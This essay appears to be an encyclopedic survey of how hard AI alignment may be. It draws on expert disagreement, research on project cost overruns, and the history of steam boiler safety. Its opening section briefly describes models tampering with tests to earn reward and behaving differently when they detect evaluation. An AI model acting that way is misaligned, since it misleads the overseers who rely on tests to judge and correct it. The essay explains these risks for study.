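# Are AI Safety Problems Tractable? Engineering Optimism and the History of Underestimated Difficulty

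## The dispute over how hard AI safety is

AI safety is research on how to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, whether through accidents, misuse, or AI systems that pursue aims nobody wanted them to have. Researchers disagree widely about how hard that harm will be to prevent. Some expect engineers to deal with the problems as they appear, much as earlier engineers dealt with exploding boilers and crashing airliners. Others expect the worst problems to appear late, in systems so powerful that nobody would be able to fix a failure. Nobody has yet built the systems that the dispute is mainly about, so people on both sides argue from how difficult other technical problems looked in advance and how difficult they turned out to be.

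### What alignment means

Much of the dispute is about alignment, the part of AI safety concerned with getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend, including when nobody can check its work. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of the dangers of AI, adds that systems must keep doing what people want "even as they become more capable".

The difficulty begins with how developers make these systems. A programmer writes each step of an ordinary computer program, so when it misbehaves, a programmer can look for the faulty line. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, consists of billions of numbers that developers set through training, so there is no faulty line to find. Training runs the model over enormous amounts of text, measures how badly it predicts each next word, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error.

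The resulting model predicts text well but is still some way from being an honest or helpful assistant, so developers train it further. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare the model's answers, and training adjusts the model's numbers to make the kind of answer they preferred more likely. In Constitutional AI, a method from the AI company Anthropic, a model does much of the rating, using a written list of principles. Developers then test the model, find behaviour they dislike, and train again.

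Nobody writes the model's aims into it directly at any point in this cycle. Developers infer them from its behaviour, which can be misleading. A model that earns reward for making a program pass its tests may learn to tamper with the tests. This is an example of reward hacking, which means scoring well on a training signal without doing the intended task. A model may also be able to tell that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. If it can, good behaviour in the test is weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

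Checking an AI's work gets harder as models improve. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) compares the problem to chess, where a grandmaster easily spots a novice's bad moves but a novice can hardly spot a grandmaster's. A superintelligence would greatly exceed the best humans at almost every mental task, so people checking its work would nearly always be the novices. Researchers working on scalable oversight look for ways to supervise AI whose work is too complex for people to check unaided, for instance by having other AI systems help. *The AI Risk Spectrum* uses the chess computer Deep Blue to make a further point. An onlooker can be confident that a much stronger player will win without being able to predict the winning moves. Similarly, it is hard to describe in advance exactly what a misaligned superintelligence would do, and therefore hard to prepare for it.

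### Optimists, pessimists and the people between them

The dispute is over whether AI safety problems are tractable, meaning solvable with the effort, time and methods likely to be available. Optimists think people can solve them as they arise, while pessimists think people probably cannot.

Optimists expect developers to make AI safe the way engineers improve other designs, by building them, watching them fail and fixing them. In a comment on Evan Hubinger's essay *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso wrote that alignment is easier than people expected because developers can "fail at it many times and still be OK". He does not expect any single new model to be far enough ahead to seize control, since training one takes a great deal of capital and progress has been smooth. He also argues that each generation of well-behaved models can help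 supervise a successor that is only slightly smarter. Tamay Besiroglu, Matthew Barnett and Ege Erdil, who founded the company Mechanize, also expect safety work to succeed, though they do not call it unnecessary.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is the best-known pessimist. Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) holds that "failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal". Methods that work on weak systems cannot be properly tested against a system strong enough to defeat them until such a system exists, and if they fail then, there may be nobody left who can fix the problem. Yudkowsky doubts that people will solve alignment with the time and number of attempts they will have, but *AGI Ruin* disclaims the view that alignment is impossible, and the argument does not require it. Nate Soares, also of MIRI, expects a "sharp left turn", a sudden jump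 in a system's abilities that makes earlier alignment techniques useless.

Many people fit neither description. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023) calls alignment solvable but current research far off track. Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, thinks today's models are fairly well aligned but expects the problem to get harder. Paul Christiano, quoted at length in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), sees no strong evidence that alignment is impossible and thinks early failures are weak evidence either way. Looking beyond the technical question, the journalist McQue describes a range of competing voices and ideologies, rather than two camps, in *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026).

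Survey evidence on AI researchers' opinions does little to settle the dispute. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a survey in which respondents read a summary of an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that an advanced AI would carry out a request literally, even where the wording misses what people meant. About 57% called this problem harder or much harder than other problems in AI, and 54% called it very important or among the most important in the field. Respondents did not, on the whole, think it more valuable to work on today than other problems. Every position above is compatible with the problem being harder than others in AI, because that comparison leaves open whether ordinary engineering will be enough and whether anyone gets a second attempt.

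### Olah's scale

In its *Core views*, Anthropic described three kinds of scenarios. In optimistic ones, existing techniques such as human feedback are already largely sufficient for safety. In intermediate ones, catastrophe is a real possibility, but a large scientific and engineering effort can avert it. In pessimistic ones, safety is "an essentially unsolvable problem" and nobody should build very advanced AI. Anthropic cautioned that the most pessimistic scenarios might look just like the optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist.

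Later in 2023 Chris Olah, one of Anthropic's founders, turned this into a graph that people on all sides still argue over. Its horizontal axis runs from easy to hard and has five marks: trivial, steam engine, Apollo (the American programme that landed people on the Moon), P vs. NP, and impossible. P vs. NP is the mathematical question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. The computer scientist Steve Cook posed it in 1971, and *Fifty Years of P vs. NP and the Possibility of the Impossible* recounts how half a century of work did not settle it.

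Three curves above the axis each show how one school of thought distributes its probability across the marks. One is concentrated at the easy end and another at the hard end. The third, which Olah labelled "Anthropic", covers most of the range. When asked how likely the company thought each scenario was, Olah declined to give an official distribution but said that colleagues' views averaged out near "a uniform prior over possibilities", meaning roughly equal weight on each, with little evidence so far to change that.

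Up to Apollo, the marks on the scale roughly measure how much work a problem takes. Saying that alignment is "as hard as Apollo" means that it needs an enormous number of people and a great deal of money, and also that it can be solved the way Apollo was. The engineers of the 1960s already had the physics of getting to the Moon, and could divide the job into parts, test the parts, and hire more engineers when they fell behind. Mathematicians have put far less labour into P vs. NP than NASA put into Apollo, yet a government that funded ten thousand new salaries could not count on a proof. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026) concludes that beyond Apollo the scale no longer measures work but how much the problem needs a new way of thinking, which is hard to buy.

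The same essay puts Apollo's cost at roughly $200 billion in today's money, which an industry that now raises such sums can afford. Clear evidence that alignment is about as hard as Apollo would be an argument for spending on that scale, but if it were clearly as hard as P vs. NP, that would be an argument for stopping.

*Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (2023) tries to make the scale more exact by defining levels according to which technique would be enough. At level 1, models turn out well by default. Human feedback is enough at level 2, and Constitutional AI at level 3. Level 4 requires scalable oversight, level 5 requires AI systems that help with the research, and level 6 requires tools that read a model's internal workings. At level 7, researchers have to experiment on systems that could be catastrophic if they escaped. Level 8 requires a theory before any experiment, level 9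 requires giving up today's kind of AI, and at level 10 alignment is impossible. The essay placed the techniques then in use between levels 2 and 3. The numbers only rank the levels, so level 8 is not necessarily twice as hard as level 4. The list improves on Olah's marks by letting two people who disagree about the difficulty identify which technique they disagree about.

### Four things people mean by "hard"

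Part of the quarrel comes from the word itself, which covers at least four different things.

A job can be hard because there is a lot of it. Clearing snow from every street in a city, for example, requires no invention, and twice as many ploughs would finish in about half the time. One reader of Olah's graph suggested replacing its axis with person-hours, which would measure only total effort.

A problem can also be hard because it needs an idea that nobody working on it has had. Adding more people who share the same assumptions doesn't help. According to *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, people who consider alignment about as hard as P vs. NP usually believe it is this kind of problem. They think most current work will not carry over to superintelligence, and that the missing advance lies in some abstract subject that few people study or that nobody has thought of.

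Some work also takes time that no amount of help can shorten. A cabinetmaker who wants to know whether a varnish lasts ten winters outdoors can get an estimate from a heated chamber, but the full test takes ten years. AI developers may not have the time that such work requires. Dickens (2026), in *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine*, imagines a company that knows how to align a superintelligence but skips the work. The work is easy, but it takes longer than the company is willing to wait with a competitor close behind.

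Finally, a job can be hard because it must almost never go wrong. Carrying a sleeping baby downstairs takes little effort and no new ideas, yet no parent would accept dropping the child once in a thousand trips. Dickens gives the example of Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot, who built a steam-powered vehicle in 1769 without brakes, which no earlier steam device had needed. By one account he drove it into a wall. The mistake was easy to fix afterwards, but if it had killed everyone, the steam engine would have been a very hard problem. A reader objected that Olah's graph, fairly read, already counts this sort of difficulty, so a problem with no second attempt belongs further along the axis than "steam engine". That seems right as a reading of the graph, but it means the axis has to measure more than effort.

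A single scale cannot capture all four. Apollo required great effort and high reliability, but few new ideas. P vs. NP badly needs a new idea, but mathematicians' failed attempts since 1971 have hurt nobody, and in that respect it is an easier problem than building a safe boiler. So the optimist may be right that developers have achieved a lot with modest effort, and the pessimist may also be right that the result has to hold without exception.

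### How an argument from history works

People who argue that alignment will turn out like bridge building or the Moon landing start by picking a reference class, the set of past cases used to estimate how a new case will go. They then look at what usually happened in those cases and adjust for how alignment differs.

Suppose a town is planning a swimming pool with a sliding roof, and the council wants to know whether it will open on time. Eight of the town's last ten public buildings opened on time, but only two of ten pools with sliding roofs in other towns did. The council can honestly report an 80% chance or a 20% chance, depending on which group it uses. It might then learn that its contractor has built such roofs before, and raise the lower figure. It would have to judge how much to raise it without any data, and a council that badly wants its pool will tend to raise it a lot.

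Arguments about AI have the same weak points and usually lack the numbers. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* predicts that AI safety will resemble air safety or nuclear safety, where engineers add layers of precaution and patch holes until the whole system is safe enough. Based on that reference class, the work will be long and tedious but will probably succeed. The essay contrasts this with cryptography, where everything can depend on a single hard discovery. A forecaster who starts from cryptography will be much less sure that patching will work.

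Christiano's remark about early failures also relies on a class of problems. He argues that a few years without a solution mean little because clean problems about algorithms "are usually solvable in 10 years, or provably impossible". P vs. NP is about as clean as a problem gets, yet in 55 years nobody has solved it or proved it impossible. One exception doesn't refute a claim about what usually happens, but it shows that the argument depends heavily on whether alignment is typical of the class. Christiano allows that alignment may instead be a messy problem made up of many easier tasks.

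Two comments under Hubinger's essay argue from different historical cases. Garriga-Alonso reasoned from bridges. Yudkowsky, in a separate comment disputing Hubinger's high opinion of one current model's values, reasoned from the alchemists, the early psychoanalysts and the first AI researchers, who were all confused about their own material and expected great results soon. Both choices are open to the same complaint, since each man already knew that the bridge-builders had succeeded or that the alchemists had failed. Choosing between the analogies requires a reason, independent of the outcome, to think that alignment resembles one more than the other. Bridge-builders could examine the wreckage and knew what a sound bridge was supposed to do. Alchemists could repeat an experiment as often as they liked, but for centuries this did them little good because they did not understand the substances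 they were using.

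## Large projects: cost overruns and unforeseen solutions

Bridges, dams and computer systems make a better reference class than alchemy because their planners forecast costs and opening dates in writing, so researchers can measure how far off the forecasts were. The measurements support one of the pessimist's claims, that people tend to underestimate how hard their own projects will be. The economist Albert Hirschman drew a more hopeful lesson from the same kind of project. He thought planners also underestimate their ability to solve the problems that come up, and that the two mistakes often cancel out.

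### The planning fallacy

In *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky used the term "planning fallacy" for a tendency they saw in scientists and writers, who keep underestimating how long projects will take despite years of missing their own deadlines. Wishful thinking explains some of this, but they noted that the tendency often persists even when forecasters are penalized for underestimating.

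One explanation for overruns is that planners look at the parts of the job in front of them and ignore how similar jobs turned out. A building opens on time only if the materials arrive, nobody strikes and the weather holds. Each problem is unlikely on its own, so it seems safe to leave out of the schedule. But with ten independent problems, each with a 10% chance of occurring, the builder has only about a 35% chance of avoiding them all.

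Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, studied 37 psychology students at the University of Waterloo in Canada who were finishing their honours theses. An interviewer telephoned each student and asked them to predict as accurately as they could when they would hand in their thesis. The student then gave two more dates, one assuming that everything went as well as it possibly could and one assuming that everything went as poorly as possible. The course coordinator recorded when each thesis arrived.

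On average, the students predicted 33.9 days and took 55.5. Their worst-case predictions averaged 48.6 days, a week too short, although in so small a group that gap could be due to chance. Fewer than a third met their main prediction, and slightly fewer than half met their worst-case one. These averages understate the delays because they exclude four students who had still not submitted two semesters later. Yet students who expected to take longer generally did (the correlation was 0.77). People can be right about which jobs are harder while underestimating all of them, and the same may be true of researchers who rank the problems in alignment.

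Remembering past delays does little on its own to correct optimistic predictions. In another of the experiments, 123 students had to complete a one-hour computer tutorial within one or two weeks. Only 29% of those who simply predicted when they would finish did so by that time. A second group first recalled how close to the deadline they usually finished such work, and 38% met their predictions, not a reliable improvement. A third group also had to work out what date their usual habits implied and describe how they might come to finish then. Of these students, 60% met their predictions, and the group was no longer optimistic on average. Their individual predictions were no more accurate, though, because they now erred about equally in both directions.

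Buehler and colleagues also asked onlookers to predict when other students would finish, and the onlookers overestimated the time needed. Outside critics may avoid AI developers' optimism, but being outsiders doesn't make them accurate.

### Flyvbjerg's record of large projects

Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish economic geographer, began collecting data on large projects in the 1990s, after finding that nobody could tell him how often they went to plan. He started with 258 bridges, tunnels, roads and railways. By 2023, when Flyvbjerg and Gardner published the book *How Big Things Get Done*, the database held more than 16,000 projects from 136 countries. Nearly 48% had finished on budget, and 8.5% had finished both on budget and on time. Only 0.5% had also delivered the benefits their planners expected.

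The Project Management Institute's *What 22,000 Projects Reveal About Success and Failure* (2026) gives almost the same shares for a larger version of the database: 50%, 8% and 0.5%. But an earlier Oxford sample of 3,022 projects produced 27%, 2.8% and 0.2%, according to Saïd Business School's *How large are megaprojects*, so the figures depend on which projects the researchers include. The smallest percentage also sounds worse than it is, because it excludes projects such as a bridge that opens on budget and full of traffic but a week late.

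Cost overruns vary greatly by kind of project. The averages below come from Flyvbjerg's data, as quoted in Friedemann's *Why large projects fail. Especially Renewable Energy* and Inside Climate News' *What Lego—Yes, Lego—Can Teach Us About Avoiding Energy Project Boondoggles*. They cover only completed projects, not abandoned ones.

| Project type | Average cost overrun |
|---|---|
| Nuclear waste storage | 238% |
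| Olympic Games | 157% |
| Nuclear power | 120% |
| Hydroelectric dams | 75% |
| Fossil fuel power | 16% |
| Wind power | 13% |
| Transmission lines | 8% |
| Solar power | 1% |

A solar farm consists of thousands of identical panels, so the installers get plenty of practice and a bad panel is cheap to replace. Engineers usually design each nuclear plant for its own site, and they cannot test a rough version first to see what breaks. Flyvbjerg concludes that they have to get it right the first time, with little experience to draw on. Language models are so far more like solar farms, since developers release new ones often and can correct in each what went wrong in the last. Pessimists claim that the first critical try will be more like building a nuclear plant.

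An average can also hide the projects that matter most. According to a review of the book, strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?*, 18% of information technology projects overran their budgets by more than half, and those overran by 447% on average. If a hundred such projects had equal budgets and the other 82 finished exactly on budget, the average overrun would still be about 80%. A firm that set aside an extra 80% for each project would usually not need it, and would still run out of money on a typical project among the 18.

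Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022) found in *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* that IT cost overruns follow a power law. This means that doubling the size of an overrun makes it rarer by a fixed factor, however large it already was. On a bell curve, overruns far above the average practically never happen. If large overruns become rarer slowly enough as their size increases, the average never stabilizes as more projects are counted, because one new disaster can outweigh hundreds of earlier projects. A firm that budgets for the typical computer system overlooks these rare disasters, and someone who judges the danger of AI by how a typical model release goes makes the same mistake.

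Chapman (2024), in *Project delivery performance*, disputes Flyvbjerg's picture, objecting that outsiders cannot check figures from a closed database. Chapman uses checkable figures for all 138 major road schemes that England's national roads agency completed between 2001 and 2016. The median scheme cost 2.4% more than planned, and in the second half of the period the typical scheme came in 6% under budget. Chapman's likeliest explanations include better estimating, stricter approval and the use of lessons from earlier schemes. Flyvbjerg and Sunstein (2015), in *The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand*, found no clear trend in cost overruns across 1,271 projects that opened between 1927 and 2011. Both results can be true, because an agency that builds the same sort of road year after year can learn to forecast its costs even if the world's builders as a whole do not improve.

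Some overruns stem more from incentives than from misjudged difficulty. Planners who compete for funds have a reason to understate costs, and Flyvbjerg and Sunstein suspect that many come to believe their own figures. AI companies seeking investment have a similar reason to call safety manageable, while organisations raising money for safety research have a reason to call it hard.

### Forecasting from similar projects

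Flyvbjerg's remedy is reference class forecasting, which starts from what happened to similar projects instead of the details of the plan. *Should we build more large dams?* (2014) breaks it into three steps: choose a class of past projects, find the distribution of their results, and compare the new project with that distribution.

In *Quantitative Cost and Schedule Risk Analysis of Nuclear Waste Storage*, Budzier, Flyvbjerg and colleagues (2019) estimated the risk that a nuclear waste store will exceed its planned cost and schedule. They had data on only 22 completed stores, which is very few for estimating how often extreme overruns happen. They therefore added 194 nuclear power stations, which had similar cost risks, to make a class of 216 projects. They left out underground mines because their cost risk was lower.

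Four-fifths of the 216 overruns were 202% or less. A government that will accept a 20% chance of exceeding its budget should therefore allow for a 202% overrun, which raises a £1 billion budget to £3.02 billion. The same calculation for time, based on 200 projects, gives an overrun of 104%, so the government should allow a little over twenty years. A government willing to take a bigger risk could set a lower budget.

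This calculation ignores whatever the engineers know about their own site. Kahneman and Tversky had proposed a way of putting such knowledge back in. In their example, an editor expects a new book to sell 12,000 copies, while books of its kind average 4,000. The editor could tell which of two manuscripts would sell better 80% of the time. Pure guessing would manage 50%, so Kahneman and Tversky convert the 80% into a score that runs from 0 for guessing to 1 for perfect foresight: 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. The corrected forecast moves that fraction of the way from the average towards the editor's hunch:

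4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies.

An editor with no predictive ability should forecast the class average, 4,000, for every book. Nobody has a track record of predicting how hard it is to align a superintelligence, so by the same rule an expert's hunch should move the forecast only slightly from the class average. But people also disagree about which class to use, and the formula doesn't determine that.

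Planners first used the method in 2004, for a proposed tram line in Edinburgh. According to Flyvbjerg's *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013), they calculated that a budget of £400 million would give an 80% chance of avoiding an overrun. *The Oxford Olympics Study 2016* lists the Netherlands, Hong Kong, Denmark and Switzerland among the other places that have used it. Flyvbjerg admits that suitable precedents are harder to find for new technologies, and that the method can miss outcomes more extreme than any on record. Precedents can be scarce even in nuclear power, where a reference class published by Britain's National Infrastructure Commission for the construction times of first-of-a-kind reactors contained only five observations.

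Yudkowsky's essay *Planning Fallacy* recommends the method without reservation for work that is "broadly similar" to past projects, which leaves open whether it works for superintelligence. Claims of novelty deserve some suspicion. Alexander Budzier, who works on the Oxford database, told the Project Management Institute that the biggest warning sign of a cost blowout is people on a project calling it unique, because they then stop learning from other projects. Pessimists make a similar claim about AI, but in defence of a high estimate of the difficulty. Budzier's warning applies more directly to a developer who thinks AI is exempt from the usual troubles of engineering.

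### The hiding hand

Hirschman thought that accurate forecasts would have prevented some good projects from starting. *The principle of the hiding hand* (Hirschman, 1967) begins with a paper mill at Karnaphuli in East Pakistan, now Bangladesh, which opened in 1953 to use the surrounding bamboo forests. A few years later the bamboo flowered, which it does only once every 50 to 70 years, and then died. The dead stalks fell apart when workers floated them downriver, and the new shoots needed years to grow. The mill had lost the source of about 85% of its raw material.

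The mill's managers imported pulp at great expense while they looked for a better source. They set up an organisation to collect bamboo from villages across the province, cut timber nearby, and started research into other fast-growing plants. Hirschman thought the mill might end up with a more varied supply than its planners had intended. If the planners had known about the bamboo's flowering, they might never have built the mill.

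Hirschman argued from cases like this that people avoid tasks that plainly depend on creativity, because creativity always comes as a surprise and nobody can plan for it. They take on such tasks only when they mistake them for routine ones. By the time the real difficulties appear, they have committed their money and reputations, so they have to look for solutions, and sometimes they succeed. Hirschman called this mechanism the hiding hand because it hides the difficulties from people who would otherwise not have started.

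This is a better argument for optimism about AI than the Moon landing. Any list of unsolved alignment problems omits solutions nobody has thought of yet, so a forecaster who counts only the known solutions will be too pessimistic. The list also omits problems nobody has thought of, and Hirschman claimed that the two omissions tend to balance. But he warned that people whom the hiding hand draws into trouble have to be "rather lucky" for the trouble to be soluble, and he hoped planners would soon learn to take risks knowingly.

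### Testing the hiding hand

Hirschman had studied 11 projects. Flyvbjerg and Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar at Harvard, tested his idea on 2,062 projects from 104 countries. They reasoned that if unforeseen creativity usually makes up for unforeseen difficulty, then when a project costs more than forecast, its benefits should usually exceed their forecast by even more. They measured difficulty by construction cost and benefit by first-year use, such as the number of passengers on a railway.

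On average, costs were 39% above the estimates and benefits were 10% below. Railways cost 40% more than planned and carried 34% fewer passengers. Dams cost almost twice the estimate and delivered 11% less. The researchers had both figures for 327 projects, and benefits exceeded their forecast by more than costs did in only 22% of them. They named the pattern in the other 78% the malevolent hiding hand, which conceals both the obstacles and people's inability to overcome them. Flyvbjerg and Dirk Bester also found that the types of project with large cost overruns tend to have large shortfalls in benefits, according to the blog Conversable Economist (2021).

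Some projects do fit Hirschman's hiding hand pattern. The Great Belt toll bridge in Denmark cost 45% more than planned, and its benefits exceeded the forecast by 90%. But someone who collects only such cases will overestimate how common the pattern is, just as someone who interviews only successful entrepreneurs may overestimate how often boldness leads to success.

Some of Hirschman's defenders replied that his critics had inflated a small, suggestive idea into a law in order to refute it. The economist Philipp Lepenies objected to treating the idea as a testable theory at all. The dispute also concerned a project's wider effects on a country's development. In an example from Hirschman's essay, long delays to an irrigation scheme in Peru led officials to rethink it, and it became a model for dividing land among small farmers. A measure of the water delivered in the first year would miss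 this effect. Flyvbjerg (2018), in *Planning Fallacy or Hiding Hand*, agreed that the hiding hand sometimes operates but maintained that it is not typical.

The defenders could have criticized the way the test sorts projects more strongly. The test puts a road that costs 2% more than planned and carries exactly the expected traffic in the same 78% as the fiascos. A project can also fail the test and still be worth building. Among the English road schemes for which Chapman had figures, 93% brought benefits at least equal to their cost. The test also cannot check Hirschman's most interesting claim, that an honest estimate would have scared people away from projects they were later glad to have, because nobody can observe the projects that honest estimates prevented.

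Flyvbjerg and Sunstein report a more encouraging record in American regulation. Companies that face a new rule sometimes invent a cheaper way to comply than anyone had predicted, and the few small studies of regulators' forecasts find errors in both directions and no consistent bias. If safety requirements for AI resemble environmental rules more than dams, this record is a better precedent for optimists than Hirschman's paper mill. But anyone who expects unforeseen solutions to appear routinely has to explain why they so often failed to appear in large projects.

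### Late solutions and lasting failures

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch makes a broader claim than Hirschman's. He argues that people can achieve anything the laws of physics allow, given the right knowledge. New problems will always appear, but all of them are soluble in this sense. On this view, if a safe superintelligence is physically possible, people lack only the knowledge to build it.

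Deutsch's argument is a good answer to anyone who thinks alignment is hopeless in principle, but it does not show when alignment will be solved. A cure may be possible in his sense and still arrive after the patient dies. Deutsch uses optimism to explain failures, which he attributes to missing knowledge, not to predict success. Yudkowsky does not claim that alignment is impossible, so he could accept all of this and remain just as worried.

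For most large projects the deadline matters less, because the builders can keep working after they miss it. In 1957 planners expected the Sydney Opera House to cost 7 million Australian dollars and open early in 1963. A smaller version opened in 1973 and cost 102 million. The overrun is among the worst on record, but the building is one of the most admired in the world. Some projects fail outright. Japan finished its Monju reactor in 1995 and closed it for good in 2016, after spending about $12 billion on it and getting almost no electricity. Even then, the country could write off the money and get its power elsewhere.

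Hirschman's argument depends on this kind of second chance. He quotes Nietzsche's maxim that what does not destroy me makes me stronger, which applies only to people who survive the trouble. He also wanted difficulties to appear late, once people had invested too much to walk away, because that is when they try hardest. Pessimists about AI worry about late difficulties because by then the system may be too capable for anyone to correct.

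An overrun in safety research could also do harm before any system reaches that point. A bridge that takes twice as long as expected opens late, because it can't be used until it is finished. An AI developer whose safety work runs late can release the model with that work unfinished.

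## Steam boilers: a century of explosions before safe design

Steam engineers also released their product before finishing the safety work. High-pressure engines spread through mines, factories and riverboats while nobody knew why their boilers burst. Boilers eventually became safe, but only after thousands of people had died, so both optimists and pessimists about AI cite them. "Steam engine" is also the second-easiest level on Olah's scale of how difficult AI safety might be.

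### Watt's warning

A steam boiler is a closed vessel of water over a fire. Pressure builds until the engine uses the steam or a valve releases it. James Watt, whose engines powered much of early British industry, used steam at only 5 to 15 pounds per square inch. Higher pressure would have given more power for the same fuel, but Watt opposed it because he thought it made explosions too likely.

In *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software* (1992; reprinted in IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter*, 2021), the computer scientist Nancy Leveson recounts how little this warning achieved. Watt's patent expired in 1800, and Oliver Evans in the United States and Richard Trevithick in England soon built high-pressure engines. In September 1803 a boiler exploded at Greenwich, near London. According to a history of steam power quoted in *Why programs fail and get hacked* (2005),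 the boy trained to run the engine had gone off to catch eels, and a labourer had stopped it without releasing the safety valve.

Trevithick complained that Watt and his business partner were spreading a false account of an explosion in newspapers and private letters. The two men sold the rival engine, so they had a commercial reason to frighten buyers as well as a sincere one. Their campaign slowed the spread of high-pressure steam engines in England but did not stop it.

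High-pressure steam spread faster in America. *High-Pressure, Part I* (2022) recounts that the first steamboats on the Mississippi were enlarged versions of boats designed for the Hudson River and fared poorly in the Mississippi's shallow, turbulent water. Boats with high-pressure engines replaced them. One of these, the *Washington*, had the country's first deadly steamboat explosion in June 1816, when the end of a boiler blew off and threw scalding water over the crew. The US Commissioner of Patents estimated that 233 steamboats had exploded by 1848, killing 2,562 people and injuring 2,097.

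Watt was right that people would die, but high pressure was not the only cause. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) reports that before 1832, exploding low-pressure boilers injured more Americans than high-pressure ones did. That comparison does not adjust for how many boilers of each kind were in use, but it suggests that keeping the pressure low would not have been enough to make boilers safe.

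### Finding out why boilers burst

Early engineers relied on two safety devices: a valve that let steam out when the pressure rose too high, and a lead plug that was supposed to melt when the boiler got too hot. Explosions kept increasing. Leveson blames this partly on ignorance of what happened inside a boiler and partly on designers' mistaken assumption that operators would be careful and competent. Operators had little training, sometimes a three-month apprenticeship, and could get more work out of the engine by overriding the devices.

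People had many theories about why boilers exploded. Some engineers believed that water in an overheated boiler split into hydrogen and oxygen, and the hydrogen then exploded. Others thought that fresh water flashed into steam when it entered an overheated boiler. Many rivermen were sure that only a sudden jump in pressure could burst a boiler.

In 1830 the *Helen McGregor* blew up at Memphis and killed about 60 people. The Treasury then paid for experiments by the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts. Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* describes how Alexander Dallas Bache's team built a small glass boiler, so that they could watch the water, and a larger iron one. The team burst other boilers in an abandoned quarry.

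When the experimenters injected water into an overheated boiler, the pressure fell, and it fell further the more water they added. When they raised the pressure slowly, the boiler exploded as violently as the rivermen expected after a sudden increase. They also found that steam pressure could squeeze some of the metals out of the alloy in the melting plugs, after which the alloy no longer melted at the right temperature. Bache's remedy was to enclose the alloy in a metal tube. A second team measured how heat weakens iron and copper.

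Metal weakens when it gets hot, which helps explain why most steamboat explosions happened at or near a dock. The pump that fed water to the boiler ran off the engine's main shaft, so it stopped when the boat stopped. The crew kept the fire burning to save time when they left, and the water boiled away. The metal it had been cooling then overheated and lost its strength. Rivermen knew from experience that low water in the boiler was dangerous, but they didn't know why.

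The Institute finished its reports in 1836 and 1837. Few people on the rivers read the report on explosions, which had a separate printing of only 500 copies. In 1849 the government distributed long extracts from it in 10,000 copies of another report, and Langlois and colleagues take that year as the turning point in popular understanding. Until then, most people who ran boilers had worked for more than a decade without the Institute's results.

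### The steamboat laws

Some remedies had gone unused even longer. In 1817 a committee in Philadelphia recommended that every steamboat carry two safety valves, one of them locked so the crew could not tamper with it, and that builders test their boilers. The state legislature ignored the proposal. A British parliamentary committee recommended frequent inspections the same year, also without effect. Senator Thomas Hart Benton, who helped defeat a later American bill, said he had travelled widely by steamboat without an accident and always asked whether the machinery was in good order.

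In April 1838 the steamboat *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati and killed at least 150 people. Congress passed its first steamboat safety law that year. The law required inspections but set no standards for them, and inspectors lived on the $5 fee each boat's owner paid them, so an inspector who failed many boats could expect less business.

A second law, in 1852, made inspectors federal employees. Every year they had to fill each boiler with water and pump it up to one and a half times its working pressure. Water hardly expands when a vessel cracks, so a weak boiler could fail this test without killing anyone. The law also required a locked safety valve and an adequate supply of water, and it let inspectors license engineers. The Philadelphia committee had wanted much of this 35 years before.

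Langlois and colleagues estimated both traffic and accidents on the Mississippi and the other western rivers, so we can see how dangerous a journey was. The table below combines their yearly figures. A person-mile is one person travelling one mile.

| Years | Explosions | Deaths | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1825–31 | 29 | about 215 | 40 | about 295 |
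| 1832–38 | 61 | 723 | 22 | 257 |
| 1839–45 | 61 | 450 | 10 | 77 |
| 1846–52 | 90 | 1,107 | 8 | 101 |
| 1853–60 | 47 | 578 | 2 | 28 |

The explosion rate had fallen by about four-fifths before the second law took effect. Deaths rose anyway, because people travelled about 55 times as many miles in 1860 as in 1825. A correspondent of Scientific American later recalled that disasters had been "constantly on the increase" before 1852, which was true even though any given journey had become much safer. Total harm from AI could rise in the same way if each new model misbehaves less often but people give it far more to do.

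The 1838 law had no measurable effect, but the 1852 law apparently reduced explosions. In 1853 the explosion rate was less than a quarter of what the earlier trend predicted, and in 1860 it was still about 40% below the prediction. Some of the improvement was probably due to equipment that came into wide use just before the 1852 law, including glass water gauges, stronger boiler ends, and the "doctor" pump, which kept feeding the boiler while the boat was docked. Not every official remedy was well received. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) treats the Evans safety guard, which the Treasury introduced, as a failure of scientific technology.

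### Boilers on land

The worst steamboat disaster came in 1865, 13 years after the second law, when the badly overloaded *Sultana* exploded on the Mississippi. More people probably died than on the *Titanic*, according to an article quoted in *Steamboat Act of 1838 and 1852*. Design World attributes the explosion to low water, which sloshed onto hot metal as the top-heavy boat swayed and raised the pressure. Bache's experiments give some reason to doubt that the pressure rose this way, since adding water to an overheated boiler had lowered it. People still disagree about how particular boilers failed, though engineers long ago learned how to prevent most failures.

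Congress had not extended the 1852 law to locomotives or factory boilers, which continued to explode. History Skills' *The dangers and disasters of early steam technology* reports more than 1,200 boiler explosions in the United States between 1880 and 1890. Britain began enforcing high standards in the later 19th century. In 1905, boiler explosions killed 14 people there, compared with 383 in the United States, which had about twice the population.

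American standards improved when insurance companies began to cover only carefully built and operated boilers. An insurer has to pay for an explosion, so it has a better reason to find a cracked plate than an inspector whose income depends on the owner's goodwill. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers first published a uniform code for boiler construction in 1915. States could then write the code into law, and manufacturers could build to one set of rules instead of many.

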